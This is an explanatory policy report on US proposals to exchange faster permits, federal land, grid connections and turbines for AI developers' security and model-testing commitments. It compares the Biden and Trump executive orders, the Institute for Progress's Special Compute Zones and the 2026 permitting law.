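# Faster Access to Permits, Power and Chips in Exchange for AI Safety Commitments

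## What would be traded, and who controls it

Companies train and run advanced AI models in data centres, large buildings that are full of specialised chips and can use as much electricity as a city. Building one in the United States requires land, permits, a power supply and chips, and public bodies control part of the access to each. Some policy researchers want the federal government to use that control to give faster access to AI developers who accept duties to protect their models or limit the harm the models can do. Others would speed up access without requiring such duties, and a third group would settle AI safety through legislation before any bargaining over permits.

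A developer might want a one-gigawatt data centre, which would use as much power as about 750,000 American homes. Companies typically ask for a gigawatt within two years, but Osmonbekov (2026), in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*, reported that the power projects that came online in 2025 had taken a median of five years from their first request for a grid connection. If ordinary reviews would let the developer's site open in 2031, a federal agency could offer to make it 2029 by leasing the company government land and finishing in two years an environmental review that usually takes four. In return, the company would sign a contract to guard its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and that let anyone who copies them run it) against foreign intelligence services, and to let government testers examine each new model before release.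 If the company broke either promise, the agency could end the lease.

Saving two years on the review helps only if the review was the slowest step. Companies can generally pursue the main approvals in parallel, as the White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) points out, so a site whose turbines arrive in 2031 gains little from a permit in 2027.

An arrangement like this is a conditional fast track, in which a government grants faster or easier access to infrastructure only to those who accept stated safety or security duties. The duties are binding, meaning that a breach has a legal consequence set in advance. By contrast, a company that voluntarily pledges to test its models gets no permit in return and doesn't lose one if it stops testing.

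A general legal duty is binding, but it applies to every company in its scope, including those that want nothing from the government. In the electricity sector, a similar obligation exists both as a general duty and as a condition of faster connection. A 2025 Texas law requires data centres to take part in schemes to cut demand and to accept disconnection first in a shortage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025). The Southwest Power Pool, a regional grid operator, instead offers faster connection to large users who accept limits on their service, as Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist explain in *Large Load Reform*. Federal regulators approved that scheme in June 2026, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). The scheme has the structure of a conditional fast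 track, though its conditions concern electricity rather than AI models.

Two other policies can look similar. A conditional subsidy offers companies money rather than faster access. The AI Now Institute's *Oppose State "Special Economic Zones"* describes zones in which companies receive tax breaks in exchange for local investment, and objects that the benefits rarely reach residents. A moratorium stops construction or permitting and offers no one a faster route. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* records that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed the first statewide moratorium on data centre permits in July 2026.

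### The scarce inputs and their gatekeepers

No single body could deliver the whole of the developer's two years. The table sets out the position in the United States in 2026.

| Input | What makes it scarce | Usual wait | Who can shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | Zoning rules and local opposition | Varies widely; can run to years | City or county; the state; a federal agency on land it owns |
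| Environmental and air permits | Separate reviews by several agencies | About 4 years for a full federal impact statement; 1.5–2 years for a wetlands permit | Federal agencies for their own reviews; state agencies for most air permits |
| Grid connection | More requests than the grid can quickly study and serve | Up to 7 years for large users in some regions; over 5 years for power plants | Utility or grid operator, under federal and state rules |
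| Generating equipment | Turbine orders exceed factory capacity | About 3 years to more than 5 for gas turbines | Manufacturers; the federal government, if it gives some orders priority |
| Chips | Demand from AI companies for a limited supply | No standard wait; depends on the maker's allocation | Chip makers; the Commerce Department for exports |
| Public computing power | Few publicly funded machines, many applicants | Depends on each programme's award rounds | The agency that owns or funds the machines |

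The shortage of land is mostly a shortage of permission to build on it. Cities and counties decide through zoning what an owner may build, and voters sometimes decide directly. In June 2026, 86% of those voting in Monterey Park, California, backed a ban on data centres, the first enacted by American voters. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, lists state and local zoning among the most common reasons energy projects fail. It proposes leasing sites from the Defense and Energy Departments, where those zoning rules would not apply.

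Permits come from many offices, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, found no federal process that applies to every data centre project. State and local agencies issue most of the permits that the federal Clean Air Act requires before construction of a new source of pollution. Virginia had over 660 data centres in November 2025 and listed 184 such air permits for them, the vast majority for backup diesel generators. A campus that burns gas for its everyday power emits more and can need the stricter permit for major sources of pollution.

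Power plants and the data centres that use their electricity wait in separate queues to connect to the grid. The approval and physical work required is called interconnection. For a typical plant, the time from request to commercial operation rose from 22 months in 2008 to 36 in 2015 and 55 in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2025). The laboratory's next edition, which the American Public Power Association summarised in July 2026, found 2,061 gigawatts of generation and storage still waiting, 10% less than a year before. Much of that capacity will never be built; only 13% of what developers requested between 2000 and 2020 was running by the end of 2025. For large electricity users, the wait has reached seven years in some regions, according to Majkut and colleagues.

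Several bodies share authority over these connections, and the division between them is disputed. The local utility or the regional grid operator studies each request. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while state commissions decide how utilities recover their costs from customers. On 18 June 2026 FERC gave the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction 60 days to defend their rules for large users or propose new ones. The orders did not themselves change any operator's tariff, as the law firm Foley & Lardner noted in *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*.

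PJM, the grid operator whose region includes Virginia, proposed cutting power to large users that do not bring matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's proposals, finding that this one intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The major grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November. PJM's would study power plants and large users together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). So a federal agency that promises a developer an earlier connection would need a utility, a grid operator and perhaps a state commission to help deliver it.

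Some developers avoid the queue by building gas plants on their own sites, but turbines are scarce. Global orders stand at 110 gigawatts against 60 to 70 gigawatts of manufacturing capacity, according to Foley & Lardner, citing the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts in July 2026 and was taking reservations for 2031, as Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. Mitsubishi Power was signing contracts for delivery between 2031 and 2034, and one of its executives put the industry's wait at five years or more in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). Siemens Energy's wait is shorter, at about three years according to EUCI, after the company added capacity for medium-sized turbines. The wait therefore depends on the manufacturer and probably on the size of the turbine.

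Governments issue permits themselves but depend on manufacturers for turbines. In the United States, the Defense Production Act lets federal officials require manufacturers to fill certain orders first. In *Compute in America*, Arnab Datta of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests using the Act to give data centres priority. Until factories expand, though, giving one buyer a turbine early delays another buyer's. A faster environmental review need not delay other applicants if the agency has enough staff.

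AI chips were also in short supply in early 2025, according to the Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones*. Chipmakers decide which customers to serve first. The US government's most direct control over chips is through export licences. *The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook* (2025), a collection of proposals from the Institute for Progress and three other policy organisations, includes a proposal for conditional controls on AI chip exports. A government can also offer public computing power, which is time on machines that it owns or pays for. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 that awards such time to researchers. An agency can attach conditions directly to these awards, but the awards matter more to universities and small firms than to a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the day), which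 has far larger clusters of its own.

### NEPA and the federal trigger

The four-year review in the developer's case comes from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to consider the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of their major actions. An agency can do this by applying a categorical exclusion (for kinds of action that normally have no significant effect), writing a fairly short environmental assessment, or preparing a full environmental impact statement. In January 2025, before President Trump's July 2025 order to accelerate federal permitting for data centres, the White House put the average time for a full statement at about four years.

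NEPA imposes duties on federal agencies, so it applies to a private project only when an agency has a decision to make about it. A project triggers such a decision when it needs federal land, a federal permit or federal money.

Suppose a company buys farmland, persuades the county to rezone it and takes its power from the local utility. The state's environmental office issues an air permit for the backup generators under a federal law, but the permit is a state decision. If the site has no protected wetlands and the company takes no federal money, no federal agency has a decision to make and NEPA does not apply.

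If the same building were on land owned by the US Department of Energy, the company would avoid the county's zoning process. But the lease would be a federal decision, so the department would have to carry out a NEPA review before committing the land. Anthropic therefore asks for faster reviews as well as federal sites. Its request includes a "programmatic" review, a single study of the environmental effects that many data centres share. In July 2025 the department selected four of its own sites for data centres and power plants, and planned to invite private partners to develop them.

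Many projects fall between these two. Filling in a wetland on private land can require a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, and a new nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Work away from the data centre can also require federal approval. Fervo Energy's geothermal project for Google needed approval from the Bureau of Land Management because some of its drilling sites are on federal land.

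The trigger determines what an agency can offer in a conditional fast track. The agency can speed up only the reviews it conducts. It conducts none for the farmland site, so it would have to offer something else, such as a loan for the power plant or priority for a turbine order.

### Security duties and safety duties

These proposals contain two kinds of commitment, security and safety, and the developer in the opening case made one of each. Its promise to guard the weights is a security commitment, a duty to protect models, facilities and data from theft, sabotage or unauthorised access. Another would be a promise to check imported power equipment for hidden communication devices, a risk that Anthropic raises about components from China. The developer's promise to let government testers in before release is a safety commitment, a duty about what a model may do or how its developer tests,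 reports and limits its dangers. Another would be a promise to report serious incidents within a fixed number of days. The pre-release testers would probably come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models.

A developer can meet one kind of duty and fail the other. Even a model that spies can't access may help a customer plan a cyberattack. A developer may also test a model carefully and then have its weights stolen by someone who can remove the safeguards.

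Proposals to offer faster access in exchange for duties more often ask for security. Special Compute Zones, the main American example, would have the federal government help finance power plants and expedite permits for AI sites of at least five gigawatts, and would require investment in security in return. The Institute for Progress argues that developers spend too little on security because they are racing one another. A company that paid for defences against state-backed hackers would risk falling behind, while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on the public. If quick access to energy depended on security, the spending would make commercial sense for each firm. The government could also contribute the expertise of its intelligence agencies, which know the attackers better than private companies do.

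Security terms also suit a lease or permit better than safety terms do, because locks, networks and staff vetting belong to a particular site, whereas a safety duty has to follow the model to every data centre that runs it. Developers already want to keep their weights from competitors, so the government is pushing them to do more of what they already want to do. Inspectors may also find a security standard easier to check than a claim that a model is safe. But the argument about racing applies to safety too. A developer that delays a release for safety tests bears the whole loss from the delay and shares the benefit with everyone, so someone who accepts the Institute's reasoning about theft could ask for safety duties on the same grounds.

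## The case for exchanging speed for commitments

The Institute for Progress's case for Special Compute Zones depends on two claims: that racing makes companies spend too little on security, and that faster access to energy is valuable enough to persuade them to spend more.

### Why companies might spend too little on security

The Institute for Progress points out that training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of money and electricity, but a thief can use it fairly cheaply. The Institute worries most about China, whose armed forces could benefit from a stolen American model. The developer would lose some business after such a theft, while the loss of military advantage would fall on the whole country. In an essay for the Institute, Sella Nevo, who led a study of model security at the research organisation RAND, describes how a foreign government could plant a backdoor in an AI system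 for use in a future war without affecting the developer's peacetime profits.

There is good evidence that protection was weak when the Institute made its proposal in 2025. The RAND study had compared developers' security practices with the measures needed against different attackers, and concluded that stopping sophisticated attackers would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be". Nevo's essay uses the study's five-level security scale, on which Google DeepMind was then planning to reach only level two, even for models that substantially increased someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Level two keeps out opportunistic professional hackers, but not crime syndicates or disloyal employees.

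It is harder to show that racing causes the weakness. Nevo acknowledges that companies already have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property, and the Institute blames a lack of expertise as well as cost. Nevo also writes that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. If so, a company couldn't reach level five just by spending more and launching later, because some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet. Nevo proposes that the government first help develop the tools, and leaves open whether companies should later be required by law to adopt them, rewarded for doing so or left to choose.

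Racing could discourage companies from adopting the safety measures that already exist. In a simple example with invented numbers, firms A and B are building similar data centres that will open on the same day. Strong security delays a firm by three months, the fast track saves it six, and each firm cares only about its lead over the other.

| Policy | Firm A | Firm B | A opens | B opens | Who leads |
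|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fast track | Skips security | Skips security | On time | On time | Neither |
| No fast track | Invests | Skips security | 3 months late | On time | B by 3 months |
| No fast track | Invests | Invests | 3 months late | 3 months late | Neither |
| Fast track offered | Accepts | Accepts | 3 months early | 3 months early | Neither |
| Fast track offered | Accepts | Declines | 3 months early | On time | A by 3 months |
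| Fast track offered | Declines | Declines | On time | On time | Neither |

Without the fast track, A does better by skipping the security work whatever B does. If B skips it too, A stays level instead of falling three months behind, and if B does the work, A gains a three-month lead. B faces the same choice, so both firms skip the work and both models stay easy to steal, even though neither firm would have fallen behind if both had done the work.

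The fast track reverses the choice. A firm that accepts spends three months on security but saves six, so it opens three months early. A therefore needs to accept in order to keep up with B if B accepts, and gains a lead by accepting if B declines. Both firms accept and both models get better protection. (Both also open earlier than they otherwise would have, which could make the wider race more dangerous.)

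Suppose B declines anyway because it already has a site with power and the fast track would save it no time. It falls three months behind A, but accepting would have put it six months behind. B's model stays unprotected, and a foreign intelligence service that can't get into A's data centre may steal it instead. If the two models are about equally capable, A's security has done the public little good.

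The bargain also fails if the fast track saves less time than the security measures add. If turbines arrive late and a faster permit therefore saves only two months, a firm that accepts opens a month later than if it had declined, so both firms go back to declining.

A law that required the same security from both firms would also remove the temptation to skip it. Both would open three months late, and neither would gain on the other. The fast track also keeps American companies from losing those three months to competitors abroad, which matters a great deal to the Institute because it wants to keep the United States ahead of China. Someone who would welcome a three-month delay would prefer the law.

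### What faster energy is worth to a developer

The Institute claims that energy is the best thing to offer because chips are expensive to leave idle. In early 2025, it estimated the capital cost of a data centre at about $45,000 for each Nvidia H100, then a common AI chip. Spread over four years, that came to $11,250 a year, compared with about $550 a year for electricity. On those figures, leaving a chip idle for six months wastes about $5,600 of investment, roughly ten times its annual electricity bill.

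Developers can therefore afford to pay well above the market price for power that arrives sooner. Microsoft agreed to do so in a 20-year contract for the whole output of a restarted nuclear plant at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Anthropic has asked the government for faster permits and grid connections, so at least one frontier developer wants what the Institute proposes to offer. But a rich company can buy some of its power without a government programme, as Microsoft did, and this weakens the government's negotiating position.

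The government can offer certainty as well as speed. In a 2025 talk, Datta argued that permits take so long partly because agencies fear lawsuits and prepare each review to survive in court. The Cardinal-Hickory transmission line began its public regulatory process in 2014 and had its first approvals by 2020, but lawsuits delayed completion until 2024. Investors who can't predict such delays demand higher returns, so a reliable date can be worth money even if it isn't early.

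The Institute lists several legal tools for providing that speed and certainty. It suggests that the government use the Defense Production Act to move data centres up the queue for turbines, and for parts and materials such as the special steel in transformers. The Act also lets the president lend money to expand production, and the Institute would attach security conditions to these loans.

The Institute also wants more categorical exclusions under NEPA, so that federal loans can pay for design work and early orders of materials before the full environmental review ends. Under the rules it describes, the developer of a small nuclear reactor might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before receiving any of its federal loan.

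Other tools on the list are far more aggressive:

- Agencies could use the emergency provision in the NEPA regulations, as the Defense Department did during the Gulf War in 1990, to replace the normal review with a quicker one.
- They could classify environmental documents, which would make it harder for opponents to challenge a project in court.
- The Secretary of Defense could exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act on national security grounds.
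- Officials could rely on a clause that allows lending under the Defense Production Act "without regard to the limitations of existing law". The Institute thinks this might let them waive NEPA and override state and local restrictions such as zoning.

The Institute acknowledges that waiving NEPA in this way would break with current practice. It would also take legal protections away from people who live near the sites and have no part in the bargain. If a court later rejected the waiver, a developer that had already paid for its security might lose the months it had been promised it would save.

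### What companies would owe in return

The security duties would apply to the companies that build, operate and use the data centres. This matters because a developer may rent machines in a building that another company owns. The Institute would have all of them comply with existing government standards, including these:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, Level 3 | Defence contractors' protection of sensitive information against highly skilled, often state-backed hackers |
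| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that handle highly sensitive but unclassified government data |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, "Optimal" level | Giving each user access only to what a task requires, with automatic monitoring |
| Secure Software Development Framework and its AI supplement | Reducing weaknesses in software, including the software behind AI models |
| SP 800-171 | Protecting sensitive unclassified information |
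| FIPS 140-3 | The design and operation of hardware that processes sensitive data |

The government wrote these standards for other purposes, and the Institute doesn't think they would be enough to stop the most sophisticated attackers, so it wants security agencies to help directly. Government red teams would stage regular attacks on the data centres to find weaknesses. The FBI and other agencies could screen staff with access to sensitive hardware or data, and watch for insiders who might steal it. Intelligence agencies could track equipment shipments and check devices before they enter the building.

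Companies would benefit from this help, which would offset some of the burden of their commitments. Some may also be rewarded for work they have already done. A cloud company that sells to the government, for example, might already hold one or more of these certificates for part of its business, and requiring them for that part would not make the public any safer.

The Institute cites as precedents federal programmes that attached security duties to funding. Under a 2009 programme to modernise the electricity grid, companies had to carry out cybersecurity plans to receive grants. The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, goes further by requiring recipients to certify that they won't expand certain advanced manufacturing in countries such as China. The Commerce Department can reclaim the money if they break the conditions. These examples show that companies will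 accept security duties in exchange for federal support. They are a weaker guide to a bargain over speed, because once a company has saved two years, an agency can't reclaim them as it could a grant.

None of the duties on the Institute's list concerns what a model may do. In a submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, the Institute for Progress (2025) recommended that the government build a fast way to evaluate models for national security risks, but it kept this separate from the terms of the zones.

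### Executive Order 14141

The US government came closest to exchanging speed for commitments with Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), which President Biden signed on 14 January 2025. President Trump revoked the order that July, but it remains the fullest official draft of such a bargain.

The order directed the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites on their land where companies could build frontier data centres. Companies would compete for the leases. Agencies would give the winners' permits priority, assign staff to their environmental reviews and prepare one broad study of the effects common to such data centres. The aim was to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025 and have the sites running at full capacity by the end of 2027. The companies would pay all costs, including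 the cost of the reviews and a market price for the land.

Section 4(h) listed the terms that the departments had to put in the leases or contracts. They could leave a term out if they lacked the legal authority to impose it or judged it contrary to the public interest.

Under term (iv), companies had to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards that covered model weights as well as buildings and equipment. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would choose the standards with its AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Another clause gave the Defense Department a year to write stricter rules for the computing hardware on its sites, including FedRAMP's high-impact standards and penalties for violations. The Energy Department had to impose much the same requirements on its own sites, as far as the law allowed.

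Term (v) required whoever owned or operated a frontier data centre on a federal site to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute. The agreement would facilitate joint research and evaluations to assess risks to national security and other significant risks. It would cover any model that a company developed, modified, ran or stored at the site, including a model trained elsewhere. This partly answers the worry that a lease for one site is a poor way to impose a duty about models. It left a possible gap, though, because a property company could own and operate the data centre and rent its machines to a developer. The property company would then sign the agreement while the developer controlled the model.

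The order did not require a model to pass any test, and it set no limit on release. If government testers had found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could still have released it without breaking any of the listed terms. The evaluations might have warned officials early, and a developer might have held back a model after bad results, but that choice would have been the developer's, as under a voluntary pledge. The order also required penalties for breaches of hardware security, but no equivalent penalties for evaluations.

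Term (vi) required companies to report who was investing in the data centre and in the models that ran there. The departments could require them to limit the involvement of anyone who posed a national security concern. Term (vii) required companies to help the government use AI for defence and intelligence, take part in regular assessments of how their models affected national security, and sell the government access on market terms or better. Parts of term (vii) would have suited the developers, since it gave them a large customer.

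Term (viii) was meant to help smaller companies. Data centre owners and operators had to draw up plans to offer startups and small firms, on equal terms, computing power that they weren't using for frontier training or had not otherwise allocated. The order required only a plan and set no minimum amount. A company that used nearly all its chips for training would have had little to offer.

The order also included rules to protect competition when the departments chose the winners. They had to consult the Attorney General about the effects of their choices on the AI market, and the order encouraged the chair of the Federal Trade Commission to take part. They had to consider how each choice would affect competition and whether the applicant already had another federal site. If groups of small or medium-sized organisations submitted qualified joint proposals, the departments had to choose at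 least one, subject to the same exceptions for law and public interest. Small applicants could get technical help. Even so, they would have had at most 30 days to submit a detailed plan for financing and building a frontier data centre, which would have been much easier for a company that had built one before.

Several other conditions had little to do with AI security or safety. Companies had to obtain enough new clean power to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour. Gas plants counted as clean only if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide. Developers also had to buy, or plan to buy, some of their advanced chips from American factories. When choosing winners, the departments had to consider whether applicants would pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices and sign a collective agreement with construction unions before hiring.

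The Institute for Progress supported the idea behind the order but had three criticisms of it. Tim Fist, the Institute's director of emerging technology, repeats them in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*:

- The order had no comprehensive plan for speeding up the NEPA reviews that its use of federal land would trigger, and it did nothing to relieve the shortage of gas turbines.
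- Requiring clean power ignored the need for gas in the near term, when newer sources such as advanced geothermal plants and small nuclear reactors would not be ready.
- The security requirements were too weak to keep the most important AI technology from being stolen.

The first criticism is fair on turbines but somewhat harsh on permits, since the order provided staff, a shared study and deadlines, but it lacked the emergency powers and waivers that the Institute wanted. The third is hard to assess because NIST had not yet chosen most of the standards.

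The clean-power criticism is the most damaging to the order as a bargain, as the two-firm example shows. The fast track in that example saves six months, and security takes three. If waiting for clean power adds another four, a company that accepts opens a month later than it would have without the deal. It therefore declines, and the public gets neither the clean power nor the security. Every condition uses up some of the same limited benefit, so someone who wants strong safety duties from a fast track has a reason to leave other worthy causes out of it.

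### Who else supports the exchange

In 2025, the Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* invited comments on plans to host data centres. The target, as in Biden's order, was for operation to begin by the end of 2027. Two Washington think tanks that work on national security asked for security requirements in their responses.

The first was the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) recommends offering federal land with quicker and more predictable environmental reviews, together with security controls that go beyond ordinary commercial standards. The Department of Energy would work out those controls with other agencies and companies, and ask developers about joint security research. This is close to the Institute's bargain, though CNAS gives the department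 more freedom to decide what companies must do.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' (FDD) *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) proposes that every project keep a list of its software components so that operators can find hidden weaknesses. Developers would also have to show how their sites would keep working during a cyberattack or extreme weather, including by using manual controls. FDD wants records of how AI models were built, what data went into them and when they were retrained. It wants the Department of Energy to include such requirements in its invitations to developers.

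These records go beyond protection from theft. FDD also proposes government test facilities where specialists would try to mislead AI systems or corrupt their data, but it is mainly concerned with AI that helps run energy infrastructure. Testing whether such a system can spot a fault on the grid would provide little evidence about whether a frontier model could help someone design a weapon. Among these proposals, the evaluation agreement in Biden's order is still the clearest attempt to obtain safety as well as security in exchange for faster access.

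The department has since used leases that could carry such duties. In October 2025 it invited proposals for data centres and power plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of its nuclear research sites. The Department of Energy (2025) reserved the right to enter the property at reasonable times, to approve or refuse any sublease, and to end the lease under conditions set out in the lease. Enforcing a security duty would require powers much like these. The department planned to judge proposals on technological readiness, financial viability and plans for obtaining permits, according to its *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers*.

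Adding a real safety duty to such a lease would create a timing problem, because the developer benefits from a faster permit once, when its data centre opens, while a duty to test every model before release delays each one. Suppose each round of testing takes one month. A fast track that saved six months would make up for the delays to the first six releases, but from the seventh onwards the developer would have lost more time than it gained. By then it would already have its data centre, and only the threat of losing the site or paying a penalty would give it a reason to keep testing. Security has running costs too, but much of the work is done at the start, on the building and its systems.

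Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would separate the reward from the safety duty. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) proposes that AI data centres lose a tax break, which lets companies deduct equipment costs sooner, unless they earn a high rating for environmental efficiency. A separate bill would require developers to submit frontier models for testing led by the National Security Agency before release. A company with its own land and power couldn't avoid that testing by turning down a deal.

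Others have used the same kind of bargaining power for different ends. The AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* argues that Congress could make data centres on public land comply with state and local permitting rules, and let local authorities refuse them. That would give residents more control but remove one of the main attractions of federal land for developers who want to build quickly. By May 2026 the federal government was offering data centres faster permits and access to federal land, and in return expected large technology companies to pay for the power plants and grid upgrades they need, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026).

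## The case for speed without safety conditions

President Trump's main order on data centre permits offers developers faster reviews and access to federal land without setting any requirements for their AI models. Supporters see delay as the main danger because the United States is competing with China to build AI. They also argue that permit conditions pile up until nothing gets built, and that companies are responsible for their own models.

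### Why delay might be the main danger

Trump presented the major permitting law he signed in December 2026 as a way to help the United States compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). In a statement in E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*, the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote of "winning the race to AI dominance while securing our grid". On this view, a data centre that opens two years late gives Chinese developers two years to catch up, so a useful security inspection is as harmful as a pointless form that takes the same time.

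But China is also the main reason that the Institute for Progress wants security duties. If Chinese spies copied a model's weights soon after its training ended, opening the American data centre early would have helped China too. The argument works better against safety duties, because a developer that waits for test results before each release loses time to a foreign competitor that doesn't wait.

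The complaint about conditions draws on a wider frustration with American permitting. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, points out in the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Heinrich, Lee, Capito, and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that the country built the Hoover Dam and the Golden Gate Bridge "in years, not decades". Jarrod Agen, who runs the White House's National Energy Dominance Council, said permitting reform would free $1.5 trillion of energy investment from the bureaucracy, according to ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026). Both were discussing infrastructure permits in general, so their remarks don't show how much time a duty to protect model weights would add.

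Still, conditions that each look harmless can together make delay likely. If each of ten conditions has a 10% chance of delaying a project, and the chances are independent, the project has only a 35% chance of avoiding delay. With two conditions, that chance is 81%. The complaint therefore has some merit when applied to Biden's order, which has a long list of aims.

But that is no reason to drop the security conditions before the clean power ones. The order's agreement on model evaluations also wouldn't have delayed construction much, if at all, because it concerned the models rather than the building.

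One argument for speed without safety conditions is that responsibility for AI safety should rest with developers, who know their models far better than any permit office does. An official who approves a power line across public land probably has no training in testing AI. Developers also have a reason to be careful, because they can lose customers or face lawsuits if their models cause harm. Trump's order contains no explicit defence of this division of responsibility, but it deals with the buildings and leaves the models to the companies that make them.

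But permit officials don't need to test models themselves. Biden's order left that work to specialists at the AI Safety Institute. Lawsuits are also a weak protection against the worst cases. No company could pay for the damage from an engineered epidemic, so the threat of being sued can't make it take the full harm into account.

### Executive Order 14318

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14318* (2025) revoked Biden's order on 23 July. It kept the aim of putting data centres on federal land and added ways to speed up or avoid reviews on private land too.

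The benefits go to "qualifying projects". These can be AI data centres or projects that supply them, such as power lines, gas turbine factories and chip plants. A project has to meet only one of these tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

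The order defines a data centre project as one that needs more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work. Practically every data centre that fits this definition therefore qualifies by size alone, and the other tests matter mostly for suppliers. Protecting national security is one way to qualify, but a project that passes another test doesn't have to do so. A one-gigawatt data centre would qualify even if its operator protected the model weights poorly.

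The order reduces environmental review in several ways. It gave agencies ten days to list existing categorical exclusions that might help qualifying projects, and the White House's Council on Environmental Quality would work with them on new ones. The order also makes federal funding less likely to trigger a review. If federal support covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies must presume that they lack substantial control over the project, so the funding doesn't bring it under NEPA. A $400 million federal loan for a $1 billion power plant would therefore normally not trigger a NEPA review, although the plant might need one for another reason, such as being on federal land.

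This partly answers the Institute for Progress's complaint about federal loans that arrive too late. The order also told the Commerce Department to start a financial support programme, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. The Institute would have attached security duties to money like this. Under Trump's order, the support only has to be "consistent with the protection of national security", which leaves officials to decide what that means in each case.

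Other provisions deal with permits one law at a time. The Environmental Protection Agency was to ease rules under the main air, water and toxic substances laws, and to find polluted industrial sites that developers could reuse. Agencies that protect endangered species would hold one broad consultation covering ordinary construction over the next ten years, rather than a separate one for each site. The Army would consider a new general permit for building in wetlands and other protected waters. The federal permitting council could publish review schedules for qualifying projects, which would make missed deadlines easier to see.

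The two orders differ most on security and model testing:

| Subject | Biden's order (January 2025) | Trump's order (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Leases had to include security standards chosen by NIST | No requirement |
| Testing models | Site owners or operators had to sign an evaluation agreement with the AI Safety Institute | No requirement |
| Assessing models' effects on national security | Companies had to take part regularly | No requirement |
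| Computing hardware on military sites | Stricter rules, with penalties for violations | Leases are "subject to security and force protection considerations" |
| Investors | Companies had to report them, and departments could limit those who posed a security concern | No requirement |

The clause about military sites comes closest to a security duty, but it doesn't oblige a tenant to protect an AI model from theft. "Force protection" means keeping military personnel and bases safe, so a commander could use the clause to turn away a tenant who endangered the base.

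Trump's order doesn't forbid agencies from adding security terms to a lease. But under Biden's order a department needed a reason to leave them out, and now an official has to choose to add them, perhaps against the wishes of a company that wants to start building. Trump's order also reaches beyond the handful of federal sites where Biden's duties would have applied, so a condition on qualifying projects could have covered many of the largest new data centres in the country.

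### Data centres on federal land

Trump's order told the Energy and Interior Departments to offer sites after consulting industry, and to consult the Commerce Department about which companies should get them. The Defense Department could lease land on its bases through competitions. The Energy Department selected its four sites the same month.

The department's stated criteria for judging proposals at Oak Ridge do not cover how a company protects or tests its models. The department could, however, use its powers over the lease to enforce a security term if it wrote one.

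In December 2026, the department had about a year left to meet its target of having data centres operating by the end of 2027. A developer that had not yet ordered its gas turbines would almost certainly miss the date, however quickly it got its lease.

The Interior Department controls far more land than the Energy Department, much of it in western states such as Utah. The December 2026 permitting law could speed up data centres across Utah and make them harder for residents to fight, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee's bill* (2026).

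### The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, as Trump did with Biden's, so supporters of faster permitting wanted Congress to change the law. On 30 September 2026, Republican senators Lee and Shelley Moore Capito and Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA).

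The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. Fifteen Democrats, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, voted for it, and two Republicans voted against it (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The House approved it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, with the support of 46 Democrats (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Trump signed it on 3 December (White House, 2026, *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills*).

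The Act covers many kinds of infrastructure, including pipelines, solar farms and power lines, but Blum considers it a data centre bill because electricity is the biggest obstacle to new AI infrastructure.

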